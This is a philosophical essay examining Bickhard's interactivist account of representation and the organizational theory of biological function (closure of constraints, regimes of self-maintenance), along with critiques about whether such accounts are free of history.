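A mismatch is an error only if the two things were supposed to match. If a machine stores the number 7 and records the number 5 a minute later, nothing has gone wrong unless the 7 was supposed to match the later number. Likewise, if a frog's brain is set for one state and enters another, something has to make this a failure and not just a change.

A living thing must keep acting in suitable ways to maintain itself, or it ceases to exist. When it has more than one option, it must choose between them, and it will often do badly if it attempts something its situation does not allow. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, gives the example of trying to open a refrigerator for a beer in the middle of a forest. Choosing well therefore helps the organism survive, but it can do so reliably only if the organism's indications of what is possible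 are correct. On Bickhard's account, being correct is the function of these indications because the choice presupposes that they are correct. An indication fails at this function when the outcome it indicates does not arrive.

The standard is supposed to belong to the organism because the organism's own existence depends on meeting it. An observer can describe a failure to meet the standard, but it would be a failure without the observer. This also explains how trivial mistakes can be mistakes. A child who expects the underside of a block to be red and finds it blue is in no danger. The expectation is still a mistake, because the child's general ability to anticipate contributes to survival and this exercise of it failed.

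Bickhard needs a theory of function that does not depend on history. If ancestry determined what counts as a malfunction, a frog could not detect its own malfunctions without knowing about its ancestors, and the objection to Millikan would apply equally to interactivism. Bickhard gives this as his reason for proposing that function is present contribution to survival. Anyone who doubts that contributing to survival is enough for a norm will therefore have the same doubt about his account of representation.

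Even if one accepts the norm, it does not always match what the organism can detect. The bacterium swimming toward sweetener gets the readings it would get from sugar, but its swimming does nothing to keep it alive. Conversely, a bird probing the mud for a worm may find none but disturb a beetle and eat that, so the probing feeds the bird even though the anticipated outcome did not occur. Bickhard usually treats "turning out as anticipated" and "helping the organism survive" as going together, and in a well-adapted animal they mostly do. When only one of them occurs, the theory needs to specify which makes a representation true.

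The argument from choosing suggests that a representation is correct if the anticipated outcome arrives. By that standard, the bird was wrong about the worm and lucky, which seems right. But a bacterium that merely responds to its surroundings does not seem to anticipate any particular outcome, so it is unclear whether its swimming can be false rather than just unhelpful. Bickhard wants the bacterium to be the minimal case of representation, and that requires the standard to be usefulness.

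### Which presupposition was false?

When an interaction fails, Bickhard claims only that at least one of its presuppositions was false. Even if a set of conditions is together sufficient for success, failure does not show which of them did not hold. The list of presuppositions also has no definite end. A frog's snap presupposes that food is within reach, that no glass is in the way, that the wind will not carry the fly off, and so on. Bickhard accepts this and describes such content as implicit and unbounded. The frog does not need to complete the list because it does not store one.

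The missing condition may be in the body rather than the surroundings, because an action also presupposes that the rest of the body is working. If a frog snaps at a real fly and a muscle cramps, the anticipation fails even though the frog was right about its surroundings. The frog might not be able to tell this failure from one where the fly had just moved.

Learning may not depend much on identifying the cause of each failure. On Bickhard's view, the world cannot stamp a skill into a passive mind, so organisms have to try things out and drop what fails. Natural selection likewise works without identifying why a variant failed. A child can also narrow down the causes by trying something else, such as looking under the toy box.

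It matters more for the claim that organisms have access to their own content. Bickhard identifies content with what an interaction presupposes about the surroundings. The frog has access to the state it was set to enter and the state it did enter, but not to those presuppositions. A defender of Millikan could therefore say that the two theories are in the same position, since on both of them an animal can register that something went wrong without being able to inspect the content that was false. Bickhard can still say that interactive content is built into how the organism works now, whereas an ancestral history is not. That difference is real, but it concerns whether content is internal to the representation, and system-detectable error does not obviously require content to be internal.

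### Is system-detectable error too strict?

Bickhard requires that even a simple animal be able to detect its own mistakes. He considers the objection that this ability is sophisticated, and that theorists could safely leave it until they had explained basic representation. He replies that learning and error-guided behaviour both depend on it, and that even a bacterium has a simple version.

That is a good reason to want a theory of representation to leave room for error detection. It does not follow that every creature that represents must be able to detect its errors, or that any creature must be able to detect all of them. An insect that never learns anything might still have states that are true or false. Bickhard sometimes asks only that a theory leave room for error detection, and allows that some species cannot make full use of it. *Interaction and Representation* makes a stronger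 demand, that nothing can represent for a system unless the system itself could be in error about it. The frog that spits out a pebble suggests that Millikan's theory can meet the modest demand. The stronger one might exclude her theory, but it might also imply that the bacterium in the sweetener represents nothing, because its error makes no difference to it that it could use.

### Distant and abstract things

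A theory based on interaction has difficulty with things that nobody can interact with, such as numbers. Bickhard answers with a layered system. An organism might have a routine that tries an action three times before giving up. Threeness is a property of that routine, whatever the action is, but the routine does not represent the number. A second system could interact with the first as the first interacts with the world, learn to tell such routines apart from others, and so come to represent "three". A third system could do the same with the second, and there is no limit in principle to the number of levels.

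This shows where an organism might find something abstract to interact with, but it is less clear that it determines what the organism represents. The second system might be anticipating that the routine will stop after the third try, which is a fact about the routine, not about a number. To represent the number three, it would presumably have to treat three tries, three blocks and three sounds alike, and a full account would need to explain how it comes to do so.

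Representing particular objects raises a similar problem. If someone swaps the child's block for an exact copy, the child's anticipations about turning, chewing and dropping it will all still succeed. Perhaps a small child does not represent this block as opposed to one just like it. But an adult can believe that a ring belonged to her grandmother and be wrong because a jeweller once switched it, even if nothing she does with the ring will ever reveal the switch. Bickhard holds that interactive representations do not single out exactly what they represent, and he regards this as a strength, since an animal only needs to distinguish situations in ways that matter to what it can do. This is plausible for frogs but harder to accept for the belief about the ring, or for a belief about what happened on a distant star a billion years ago. Bickhard presents his accounts of the toy block and the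 number three as evidence that the approach can be extended, not as a complete theory, and this seems fair.

### Critics on two sides

Enactivists, who also see cognition as something that living things do, often reject internal representation altogether. Bickhard agrees with their criticisms of encodings but argues in *Inter- and En- activism* that they have eliminated only one kind of representation. Enactivists write, for example, of "participatory sense-making", in which people make sense of a situation together. Bickhard points out that what each person does there depends on that person's past, and that this dependence could mislead them. If so, the dependence can be in error, and Bickhard takes that to be enough for it to be true or false and therefore to represent.

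That is quite a low bar, and Paweł Gładziejewski objected in 2015 that theories of this sort set it too low. In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski accepts that representations guide action but denies that guiding action is what makes something a representation. Similarly, cars let people travel long distances, but that is not what makes them cars, since other machines do the same. Gładziejewski relies on a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, that anyone who calls a structure a representation should be able to show that it does a recognizably representational job, so that calling it one helps to explain something. Gładziejewski thinks some structures that guide action fail this test.

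Bickhard's example of the poison seems to support the objection. He denies that the nerve cell misrepresents anything when the poison binds to its receptor. But the cell is alive, it responds to its surroundings, and its response is appropriate only if the molecule is the real transmitter. A bacterium misled by a sweetener is in much the same position. If the bacterium's swimming is false, it is hard to see why the cell's response is not. Requiring a choice among several indicated options would exclude the bacterium as well as the cell.

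Gładziejewski's remedy is a theory that requires a representation both to guide action and to correspond in some way to what it represents. Bickhard had already criticized one theory of correspondence, published in 1996 by Robert Cummins, who also proposed the causal-role theory of function. Cummins described a toy car that steers by following a groove in a card. If the groove has the same shape as a maze, the car can run the maze, so the card seems to represent the maze by sharing its structure. Bickhard objects that the card's structure depends on how the car reads it. For a car that responded to magnetism along the groove, the same card would have a different structure. What the card should match also depends on the goal. If the aim were to hit a certain wall, a card that took the car safely through the maze would be the wrong one.

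These are good objections to the view that correspondence is enough for representation. They are weaker against a theory that also requires a representation to guide action, because how the system uses the card could determine both how to read it and what it has to match.

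## The organizational account and its conditions, 2009 to 2015

McLaughlin's theory made it hard to explain why the parts of a bacterium have functions when the parts of a candle flame do not, since bacteria and flames both help to keep themselves in existence. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues proposed that a bacterium differs because it makes distinct parts that contribute in different ways to keeping it going, whereas a flame keeps itself going as a single pattern of burning. They built this difference into a definition of function, which they called the organizational account. They also hoped that a part's place in a loop of mutual support would explain both why the part is there and what it is supposed to do.

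### Three conditions

A trait T has a function just in case there is a self-maintaining system S, with organization O, such that

- T contributes to maintaining O,
- O exerts constraints under which S produces and maintains T, and
- S is differentiated.

The organization of a system is the way its structures and processes depend on one another. A constraint is, roughly, something that channels a process, as an artery channels blood. Mossio and colleagues call the loop in the first two conditions *closure*, where a trait helps maintain the organization that maintains the trait. A system is differentiated if it produces several distinct structures that each contribute to the system's existence in a different way.

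The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps the blood that feeds the cells, removes their waste and keeps the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body grew the heart and keeps it alive. The body also produces lungs, kidneys and many other parts that contribute in different ways. Wright's two clauses also hold, since the heart is there because it pumps, and it pumps as a result of being there.

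Oxygen helps to maintain a differentiated body, but it fails the second condition because the body doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen useful rather than functional, and they say the same of food and gravity. One can sensibly ask what oxygen is for in the body, but the answer doesn't explain why oxygen exists.

A flame fails the third condition. Mossio and colleagues accept that it has closure, because its burning maintains the conditions for more burning. A flame may contain many kinds of molecule, but they all combine to produce one pattern, and only the whole pattern keeps the burning going. They treat convection cells in the same way. Strong enough heat from below makes billions of molecules in a thin layer of liquid circulate together in six-sided cells, each turning the opposite way to its neighbours. The molecules create the cells, and each cell determines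 which way its molecules turn, but the liquid does not produce distinct parts with different jobs.

It is less obvious that a flame makes only one contribution, since it seems to help maintain itself in two ways, by supplying itself with fuel and by supplying itself with air. So the condition has to be about structures as well as effects. Mossio and colleagues illustrate it with a set of molecules that speed up the production of more molecules like themselves. While the set contains only one kind of molecule, nothing in it has a function. If some of the molecules begin to produce a membrane that holds the raw materials together, the membrane has a function, and so do the original molecules. This is a little strange, because some of the original molecules may be doing just what they did before. It makes more sense if having a function means having a share in a division of labour, which requires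 more than one task.

### Regimes of self-maintenance

People can live without sight, so if eyes have functions, a trait can contribute to the body's organization without being necessary for life. To account for this, Mossio and colleagues group systems into classes, such as human beings, and distinguish *regimes of self-maintenance* within each class. A regime is a specific organization that a member of the class can adopt without dying or leaving the class. A sighted person relies on vision to find food and get around. Someone who goes blind must do these things differently, and so shifts to another regime. The eyes' sensitivity to light has a function because it is necessary for the first regime, but that function is dispensable because the second regime doesn't need it. Pumping blood is indispensable because every regime open to a human being requires it.

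This works well for eyes, but much depends on how finely one divides regimes. If every small change in how someone gets by counts as a new regime, then almost anything that helps will be necessary for the regime that includes it. Mossio and colleagues accept that the division depends on the context in which one defines the class, but hold that it is not arbitrary once that context is fixed.

A trait can also have more than one function, in different regimes. Its *primary* function is what it contributes to the most basic regime that produces and maintains it, and a *secondary* function is what it contributes to a more complex one. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and holding up glasses may be a secondary function. A damaged nose might still hold up glasses without warming or moistening air. A primary function, such as that of the eyes, need not be indispensable.

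Mossio and colleagues allow that the heart may have the secondary function of making a noise. In a regime that includes medicine, a diagnosis based on the noise may help keep the patient, and so the heart, alive. A contribution does not have to be frequent to count. The account therefore ranks heart noise, the standard example of an effect that is not a function, below pumping but does not exclude it.

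The ranking explains why a biologist who asks what hearts are for will mention pumping, since hearts could exist without doctors but not without circulation. But most people would say that the noise is only a useful sign of the heart's condition, even in a hospital. To fit that judgment, the account would need a reason to exclude contributions that depend on other people's knowledge, and none of the three conditions provides one.

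### Constraints and time scales

The definition relies heavily on the ideas of constraint and closure, neither of which was very exact in 2009. This matters for cases like the water cycle, in which rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea gives rise to clouds and more rain. Mossio and colleagues excluded this cycle because they considered it undifferentiated, but clouds and rivers look like distinct structures that contribute in different ways.

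Montévil and Mossio (2015) gave a more exact version in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, drawing on the theoretical biologists Robert Rosen and Stuart Kauffman. Rosen had distinguished the material that goes into a process from whatever makes the process happen, and had held that an organism produces all of the latter itself. Montévil and Mossio thought this was right but too abstract to help identify such causes in a real cell. From Kauffman they took the ideas that doing work requires constraints and that living things use work to build those constraints.

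Suppose that some process turns A into B. A thing C is a constraint on this process, at a time scale τ, just in case

- over τ, what happens to B under C's influence differs from what would happen without it, and
- the features of C that make this difference remain unchanged by the process over τ.

Montévil and Mossio state both conditions in terms of symmetry, which in physics means a change that leaves the relevant features of something unchanged. The process is asymmetric between the cases with and without C, while C itself is symmetric over time.

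An enzyme, for example, is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It binds to the molecules it acts on and changes as it does so, but it returns to its original state when it releases the product. It is therefore a constraint over the time that the reaction takes. Over much shorter times it is changing, and over much longer times it decays. Blood vessels likewise keep their shape while they carry oxygen from the lungs to the cells, although the body remodels them over longer periods. Nothing is a constraint in itself, but only in relation to a process and a time scale. (The time scale is the characteristic pace of the process and not its total length. An enzyme may digest a steady supply of milk sugar for as long as you like, but the relevant time is how long it takes to digest a given amount.)

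The heart seems to be a counterexample because it gives energy to the blood, whereas a constraint is supposed to channel a flow of energy without contributing any. Montévil and Mossio reply that the energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart's muscle cells, which belong to the process. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its chambers, fibres and the electrical connections that coordinate them. This architecture turns the chemical energy into a push in the right direction and is much the same after a beat as before.

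The reply works for hearts, but it is harder to apply to things that are useful because they get used up. A bear builds up fat and survives the winter by burning it. The fat seems to meet the three conditions of 2009, but it is not a constraint on the burning, since burning destroys it. Montévil and Mossio equate performing a function with exerting a constraint, so they would presumably have to assign the function to the tissue that stores and releases the fat rather than to the fat itself.

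### The definition of closure

Constraints wear out and must be repaired or replaced. Montévil and Mossio say that a constraint C₁, which acts at time scale τ₁, *depends* on C₂ when C₂ constrains, at time scale τ₂, a process that produces the features C₁ needs in order to act as a constraint. The dependence is *direct* if, for at least one of these features, no process at τ₂ after the one C₂ constrains helps to maintain the feature.

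For example, messenger RNA is a molecule that carries the instructions ribosomes read to build a protein. The number of copies of an enzyme that a cell makes depends directly on the messenger RNA. The enzyme's final shape depends on it only indirectly, because in animal and plant cells the new protein goes through further steps before it can work.

A set of constraints is closed if

- each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other in the set,
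- at least one other constraint in the set depends, directly or indirectly, on each of them, and
- the set does not split into two sets that each meet these conditions.

A set of constraints that meets the first two conditions has *overall* closure, and one that also meets the third has *strict* closure. On this version of the account, a part has a function when it is a constraint in a closed set.

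The requirement of direct dependence is meant to capture how tightly the parts of an organism fit together. Suppose some members of a group hunt and others cook. They rely on one another, but what the hunters do helps the cooks only after further steps, so Montévil and Mossio suggest that the group is not strictly closed. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical argument for the requirement. Organisms are plausibly more tightly integrated than groups, but it is less clear that the presence of an intermediate step is the right measure.

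### A toy cell

A hypothetical cell with three constraints illustrates the definition. An enzyme turns raw material into fatty molecules, which join the membrane and renew it. Ribosomes build the enzyme from amino acids. The membrane keeps the loose components of ribosomes from drifting apart, and they assemble into new ribosomes only when they are crowded together. The times below are invented.

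| Constraint | Process it channels | Time scale of that process | What it depends on | Time scale of its own production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Renewal of the membrane | 1 second | Ribosomes | 1 minute |
| Ribosomes | Production of the enzyme | 1 minute | Membrane | 10 minutes |
| Membrane | Assembly of ribosomes | 10 minutes | Enzyme | 1 second |

The enzyme takes a minute to make and stays the same during the second in which it acts, so it can be a constraint on the renewal of the membrane. Ribosomes take ten minutes to assemble and stay the same during the minute they need to build an enzyme. The membrane, by contrast, changes from second to second as bits of it wear out and the enzyme replaces them, but over ten minutes the losses and repairs balance, and a barrier is in place the whole time.

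Each constraint therefore depends directly on another and has another that depends on it. The set also cannot be split, because any smaller group would leave out the producer of one of its constraints. The cell is closed, and all three constraints have functions.

Subtracting the time scale on which each constraint is produced from the time scale on which it acts gives −59 seconds for the enzyme, −540 for the ribosomes and +599 for the membrane, which add up to zero. The sum is zero for any single loop, because each constraint is produced on the time scale on which the constraint before it acts. The differences cannot all be zero, since nothing stays unchanged on the time scale on which something else is producing it. Some must therefore be negative and some positive, so every closed loop must include both parts that outlast, without repair, the processes they channel and parts that survive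 only through constant renewal.

Suppose that the cell lives in a small hole in a rock, whose walls slow the current that would otherwise carry off the raw material. The rock affects the flow and the flow does not noticeably affect the rock, so the rock is a constraint, and the cell could not survive without it. But nothing in the cell produces or repairs the rock, so it falls outside the closed set and has no function. A pigment that the ribosomes made by accident would also fall outside the set if it affected nothing else in the cell, because no other constraint would depend on it. The raw material is not a constraint, because the enzyme's reaction uses it up.

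This shows that oxygen and gravity, which had both been classed as useful, lack functions in the body for different reasons. Breathing uses up oxygen, whereas gravity, like the rock, is a lasting constraint that the body does nothing to maintain.

### Where a closed system ends

A closed system can depend on the outside world in many ways, so closure has to distinguish the system from what supports it. In principle, the system consists of exactly the constraints in the closed set, but nobody has a complete list of these for a real organism. A partial list might make the heart and lungs look like a closed system, since each needs the other. Montévil and Mossio therefore apply the term "closure" only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description.

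This creates a difficulty when two organisms cannot live without each other. By the rule, only the pair is closed, although we would naturally count two organisms. Montévil and Mossio suggest measuring how densely the dependencies are packed. K(V) is the number of dependencies between constraints inside a volume V, which grows until it includes both organisms. K(V) should rise quickly within the first organism, level off at its edge and rise quickly again within the second, so the points where it levels off show the boundaries.

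The measure seems reasonable for two cells side by side, but it makes separateness a matter of degree, whereas closure is supposed to be all or nothing. It also relies on the parts of a single system being close together.

### Flames and convection cells again

The 2015 version gives a better reason for excluding the water cycle. Each stage turns into the next instead of channelling it, and outside conditions such as the ground and the sun are enough to explain the cycle's course. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) use the same point to distinguish circular causation in general from self-constraint, in which a system helps to set the conditions that govern its own behaviour.

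Convection cells also seem to lack closure if the rotating pattern is the only constraint the liquid produces, because each constraint in a closed set must depend directly on another in the set. The definition of closure would then exclude convection cells without the separate condition of differentiation that the earlier account needed.

Montévil and Mossio do not say how to classify flames, and they leave open whether any non-living system has closure. Mossio and Bich expect anything with closure to be complex enough to be alive or nearly so. They also report that theorists disagree about whether simpler systems like flames and convection cells constrain themselves at all.

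A candle shows why this is difficult to settle. The flame hollows out a shallow cup in the solid wax, which keeps the melted wax from running down the side. The cup hardly changes in the time it takes some wax to reach the flame. The flame's steady shape determines where the heat goes and so where the cup forms, so the cup seems to depend directly on that shape. If the wax's flow to the wick, its vaporizing and its burning are one process, the flame's shape also depends directly on the cup, and the cup and the flame form a closed pair. If they are three processes, the dependence is indirect, because the later steps come in between. The time scales also fit, since the flame renews itself in moments and the cup forms slowly.

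An objection to counting these steps as one process would largely apply to the toy cell too, where the production of fatty molecules and their entry into the membrane count as a single step. Montévil and Mossio also allow that processes can be described in more or less detail. Without a rule for how much detail to use, the definition does not firmly exclude the candle.

### Is closure a fact about the system?

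Two later works respond to this dependence on description in different ways. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) points out that a constraint at one time scale is a changing process at another, which makes it hard to compare systems consistently. It proposes dropping the distinction between constraints and processes and drawing a graph of which processes make which others possible. Closure is then a cycle in the graph. This avoids the time-scale problem, but candles, tornadoes and the water cycle also have closed cycles of processes, so a theory of function based on such cycles would need some other way to exclude them.

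*A Matter of Time* (2026) keeps the concept of constraints and calls for evidence of closure. Researchers should first state the time scale and boundary, then disrupt a supposed constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around it. The case for closure is weaker if the system can do without the constraint or cannot regenerate it, or if an experimenter or host supplies it. Researchers should also repeat the test with other reasonable descriptions of the system, and report how strong the evidence is instead of giving a yes or no.

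These tests would help with the candle, because a result that held under only one way of dividing up the burning would be weak evidence. But they do not entirely match the earlier account. Mossio and colleagues hold that eyes have a function even though people can live without them. People also cannot grow new eyes, and on the proposed tests both facts would weaken the case for including eyes in the body's closure.

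Even if closure is objective, it may not explain why parts are *supposed* to do anything. Mossio and colleagues argue that a self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways because "otherwise it would cease to exist", and that these conditions of existence are its norms. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, objects that norms do not follow from conditions of existence. A body would die if its heart stopped, but this causal fact does not entail that the heart ought to keep beating. Similarly, an arch would fall without its keystone, but it does not follow that the keystone ought to stay in place.

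A defender could answer that a body produces its heart, whereas an arch does not produce its keystone. This difference is real, but it is another fact about causes, and it is hard to see how adding it would turn a description into a norm. Holt found a similar gap in McLaughlin's step from what preserves an organism to what is good for it. Corti suggests that organizational theorists might instead stipulate the connection between organization and norms, though this option needs more work. Its drawback is that calling a body's needs norms would be a choice, even though what the body needs to stay alive would still be independent of any observer.

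Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, offers another defense of closure, which is to treat it as a highly general model and not as a definition. He discusses closure as part of what he calls *autonomy theory*, the wider attempt by Mossio, Moreno, Montévil and Leonardo Bich to explain living things as systems that determine themselves. Garson had argued in 2017 that organizational theories give functions to too many things. Rider thinks that some of the counterexamples can be answered, but that answering them one at a time misses the point, because each new condition will invite more counterexamples. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision all at once, so fitting some odd cases is not a defect in a very general model.

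Rider judges closure by whether it helps scientists build more specific models and design experiments. His examples include a study of how breast cells form tissue in a three-dimensional culture of fibres. The cells affect one another directly, and indirectly by rearranging the fibres around them. Researchers who think of these influences as layers of constraints can add or remove each one to find out what it does.

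This is a good reason to keep using the idea in the laboratory, and it fits Montévil and Mossio's modest description of their paper as a basis for later models. It helps less with the question Mossio and colleagues set out to answer. They gave conditions that hold "if, and only if" a trait has a function, and meant them to apply regardless of what an investigator finds interesting. A model can be useful for studying breast tissue without settling whether a candle or a trained network has parts with functions.

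## Whether the account is free of history, 2011 to 2019

Mossio and colleagues gave conditions that every function has to meet, so a single clear exception would show that the conditions are wrong. The conditions require a trait to help maintain the same system that produces and maintains it. Sperm look like an exception, because fertilizing eggs is as clear a case of a function as pumping blood, yet neither the father nor the offspring is such a system. A male donkey's body makes sperm and keeps them alive, but the sperm do nothing to keep the donkey alive. One of them may fertilize an egg and help produce a foal, but the foal's body did not make that sperm.

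A worker honeybee's sting raises the same problem. It protects the colony, but the bee usually dies after stinging a mammal because the barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of the bee's body. Artiga and Martínez (2015), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, add the example of greylag geese, which call to stop their young from trying to fly too early. The calls help the goslings but not the parent.

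Selected-effects theorists can explain the functions of sperm, stings and calls by what they did for earlier animals. It was less clear whether organizational theorists could explain these functions without also appealing to earlier animals.

### Two kinds of function, or one longer-lived system

Schlosser's definition already covered sperm, because it allows a trait to re-produce itself by leading to another trait of the same type in a new body. In 2006 Craig Delancey objected that this runs two different things together. When a heart's pumping keeps the heart going, there is one heart in one body. When sperm lead to more sperm, there are different sperm in a different body. Delancey therefore split the definition into two, which Saborido and colleagues reproduce:

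- *Self-sustaining functions.* An instance of a structure is necessary for some effect, and the effect is indirectly necessary to sustain that same instance later on. All of this takes place in a single organism.
- *Self-reproducing functions.* An instance of a structure is necessary for some effect, and the effect is indirectly necessary for a different instance of the same type to exist later on. The later instance may be in the same organism or in another organism of the same type.

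A heart has both kinds of function, because its pumping keeps the heart itself alive and also keeps the animal alive long enough to have young with hearts. Sperm have only a self-reproducing function.

Delancey agreed that a single definition would be more elegant. But he argued that anyone proposing one would have to pick out the relevant system without relying on individual organisms, or else show what we would gain from it. He doubted Christensen and Bickhard's suggestion that a species is an autonomous system, because a species has no clear boundary or stable form.

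Saborido and colleagues accept this criticism of species but still want a single definition. They argue as follows.

1. A system has to remain the same system for long enough that a part can do its work and benefit from the result. This takes seconds for the lungs and can take days for the stomach.
2. An organism changes all the time. It replaces its material, recovers from injuries and grows from an embryo into an adult. If each stage were a separate system, no system would maintain itself and nothing would have a function.
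3. The stages belong to one system because each passes its organization on to the next through a material connection.
4. Parents also pass their organization on to their offspring through a material connection, because the sperm and the egg are parts of the parents that become part of the offspring.
5. A parent and its offspring are therefore stages of one self-maintaining system. Sperm contribute to this system, and it produces them.

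On this view, looking at one donkey and looking at a donkey and its foal differ only in the length of time considered. The bee's sting also seems to fit if a queen and her daughters count as one system.

The comparison with growth is helpful, since a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are no more alike than a donkey and his foal. But the caterpillar turns into the butterfly, whereas the donkey lives on beside his foal and can die without harming it. The foal needed its father only once and he never needed it, so they lack the mutual dependence of heart and lungs that was the reason for calling an organism closed.

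It is also unclear how far the system extends. Material connections join a donkey to its siblings and distant cousins as well as to its foal. Saborido and colleagues let the boundary depend on which functions one wants to explain, but this is hard to reconcile with the aim of making functions independent of anyone's interests.

### Artiga and Martínez's argument

On the organizational account, the sperm a donkey carries today have a function partly because the larger system maintains them as a result of what sperm contribute to it. These sperm have not contributed anything yet, but earlier sperm did, by fertilizing the eggs from which the donkey and its ancestors grew. Artiga and Martínez therefore conclude that, on this account, today's sperm have a function because sperm helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce, which explains why this donkey has sperm. A historical theory of function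 would cite the same fact.

They call a theory historical (or *etiological*) if, according to it, a trait has a function because its past contributions to the fitness of an animal's ancestors help to explain why the animal has it. A theory can meet this definition without requiring that the trait did better than some rival. So even if the argument works, it does not show that the organizational account is a selected-effects theory, which requires a history of selection and not just of usefulness.

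It would still bring back the charge organizational theorists had made against their opponents, that functions are causally idle. Most sperm never reach an egg, but they have the same function as the few that do. If they have it because of what earlier sperm did, nothing a given sperm does or could do makes any difference to its function. Artiga and Martínez do not think this is much of a fault, since they accept that a thing can have a function it never performs. They object that the organizational account has the feature its defenders said it avoided.

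One could avoid this conclusion by insisting that a trait gets its function from its own activity. Then the sperm that contribute to the system would have to be the same sperm that the system maintains as a result. Artiga and Martínez point out that this makes all the semen of many generations of donkeys a single scattered object. A man would also share his semen with his father, but have his own heart. If each sperm instead has its function because it belongs to a type, then sperm and hearts get their functions in different ways, and Saborido and colleagues have accepted something like the split they set out to avoid.

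Artiga and Martínez then extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts have also helped maintain the lineage of donkeys, since donkeys without hearts would not have lived to reproduce, and the lineage keeps producing hearts. So hearts meet the conditions in the lineage, as sperm do. Unless there is a good reason to assign the heart's function to the individual and the sperm's to the lineage, the functions of hearts, kidneys and brains are historical too.

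This step is weaker. It shows that a heart meets the conditions in a lineage, but the heart also meets them within a single donkey, in seconds and without help from ancestors. One could say that a part's function belongs to the smallest system in which its effects help maintain it, which would be a donkey for the heart and a longer-lived system for sperm. The rule seems natural, but it fits poorly with Montévil and Mossio's work, which reserved the word "closure" for the *largest* set of mutually dependent constraints in a given description. If the description covered several generations, the function would then seem to belong to the lineage.

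### Leaving time out

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that the longer-lived system is not a lineage, meaning a series of parents and offspring in order of time. Closure is a pattern of dependence that one can describe only by leaving time out.

Their example is the heart and lungs. The heart at one moment helps to maintain the lungs at the next, and the lungs then help to maintain the heart at a third. This is a chain of events and not a circle, because nothing that happens at the third moment can affect the first. The circle appears only when we disregard the difference in time and treat the heart at the first and third moments as the same heart. We can then say that the heart and lungs depend on each other.

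One can do the same with several generations. A similar pattern of dependences occurs in the parent and the offspring, so one can fold the chain into a single pattern that contains no parents or offspring and no earlier or later. Whether sperm have a function then depends on their place in the pattern. Mossio and Saborido accept that it takes time to *observe* closure, because a pattern has to repeat before anyone can identify it. But they deny that a trait has to work for a while to acquire a function, and they even allow for functions performed only once in the history of life. They think a theory of function can leave open whether the semen of different generations is one object or several objects of one type.

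The reply partly succeeds. It explains why the heart's function need not depend on earlier hearts, since the lungs that the heart maintains now were helping to maintain it a second ago. But whether a description is true can depend on what happens when, even if the description leaves out dates. A map of a circular bus route shows no times, yet it is correct only if buses travel from each stop to the next, and each journey happens at some time.

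If the folded pattern is true of a particular donkey's sperm because earlier sperm led to this donkey, the theory is historical. If it is true because these sperm may lead to another donkey, the theory depends on the future or on what could happen. Mossio and Saborido say that their account is compatible with both explanations, but that does not provide a third one. Holt's related criticism is that nobody has explained in detail how abstract circular relations could account for the purposiveness of functions. Holt notes that when organizational theorists explain why a part is there, they always cite causes that operate in time.

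The reply also only partly answers the charge of idleness. Mossio and Saborido say that nothing prevents a trait's current contribution from being part of the pattern. This is true of a beating heart, but a sperm that never reaches an egg never makes such a contribution, so any function it has must be due to what other sperm do.

### The duplicate lion's first second

The differences between these versions of the theory are easiest to see with Bickhard's imaginary duplicate lion. Suppose its heart is in the middle of its first beat.

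On a *backward-looking* version, such as McLaughlin's, the heart has no function until it has helped to keep itself going. This happens soon, because the heart pumps blood into the coronary arteries, which supply its own muscle with oxygen. If Artiga and Martínez are right that hearts get their functions from a lineage, only the hearts of this lion's descendants could have functions, because the lion itself has no ancestors.

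On a *forward-looking* version, such as Schlosser's, the heart can have its function at once. But suppose a falling rock kills the lion half a second later. If a function depends on what actually happens next, the heart lacks a function because of the rock, even though nothing was wrong with the heart. It is more plausible that the heart has its function because pumping *would* have maintained it under suitable circumstances. The heart then has a function in its first second whatever happens afterwards, but one has to say which circumstances are suitable.

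On Mossio and Saborido's *atemporal* version, nobody can recognize the pattern until the lion has lived long enough for it to repeat. Once it has, the heart's function is not limited to any particular time, so we can say that the heart had it from the beginning. But the heart can have that function in the first second only because of what is about to happen or what would happen, and the falling rock raises the same difficulty as before. Here the atemporal version does not seem to differ from the forward-looking one.

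The lion is another problem because its body did not make its heart. The definitions of 2009 and 2011 required a system to *produce* and maintain a trait. Taken literally, this means the heart would have no function even after the lion had been alive for some time. The definition Mossio and Saborido use in 2016 mentions only maintenance. They explain that by "produced and maintained" they meant only that a trait must exist and last long enough to do its work, a requirement the lion's heart can meet.

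The weaker requirement also seems to fit ordinary cases better. A transplanted heart has the function of pumping blood, although the patient's body did not grow it. But organizational theorists wanted a heart's pumping to explain why the heart is there, and without the requirement that the body produce the heart, pumping can explain only why it is *still* there.

### Garson's argument

One supposed advantage of theories that do without history is that they give functions to the lion's organs. In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson argues that the best-known of these theories lack this advantage because each relies on history somewhere. He requires only that a theory distinguish functions from accidents and allow a part to fail at its function.

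Boorse's theory takes the function of a trait to be its typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a species. If a disease spreads to nearly everyone, it becomes typical, so nobody seems to be ill. To solve this, Boorse measured what is typical over a period reaching back more than "a lifetime or two", perhaps thousands of years. An accidental lion with no past then has no typical traits, so its organs have no functions.

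On Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, a trait has a function if it tends to help its owner survive in its natural habitat. They hold that if a habitat changes suddenly, the old one remains the natural one for a while. So if the Arctic ice suddenly melted, ice would still be the polar bear's natural habitat for a while, and its thick fur would keep its function. Garson suspects this is because a species' natural habitat is just the environment in which it recently did well, so that which habitat is natural depends on history.

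The causal-role theory has difficulty explaining malfunction. Its defenders usually say that a part malfunctions if it cannot do what other parts of its kind do. If every heart seized up at once, this would wrongly imply that none was malfunctioning, and the obvious remedy is Boorse's appeal to the past. Some have suggested instead that a part malfunctions when it cannot do what people want it to do. Garson objects that he would prefer not to need sleep, yet his need for it is not a malfunction.

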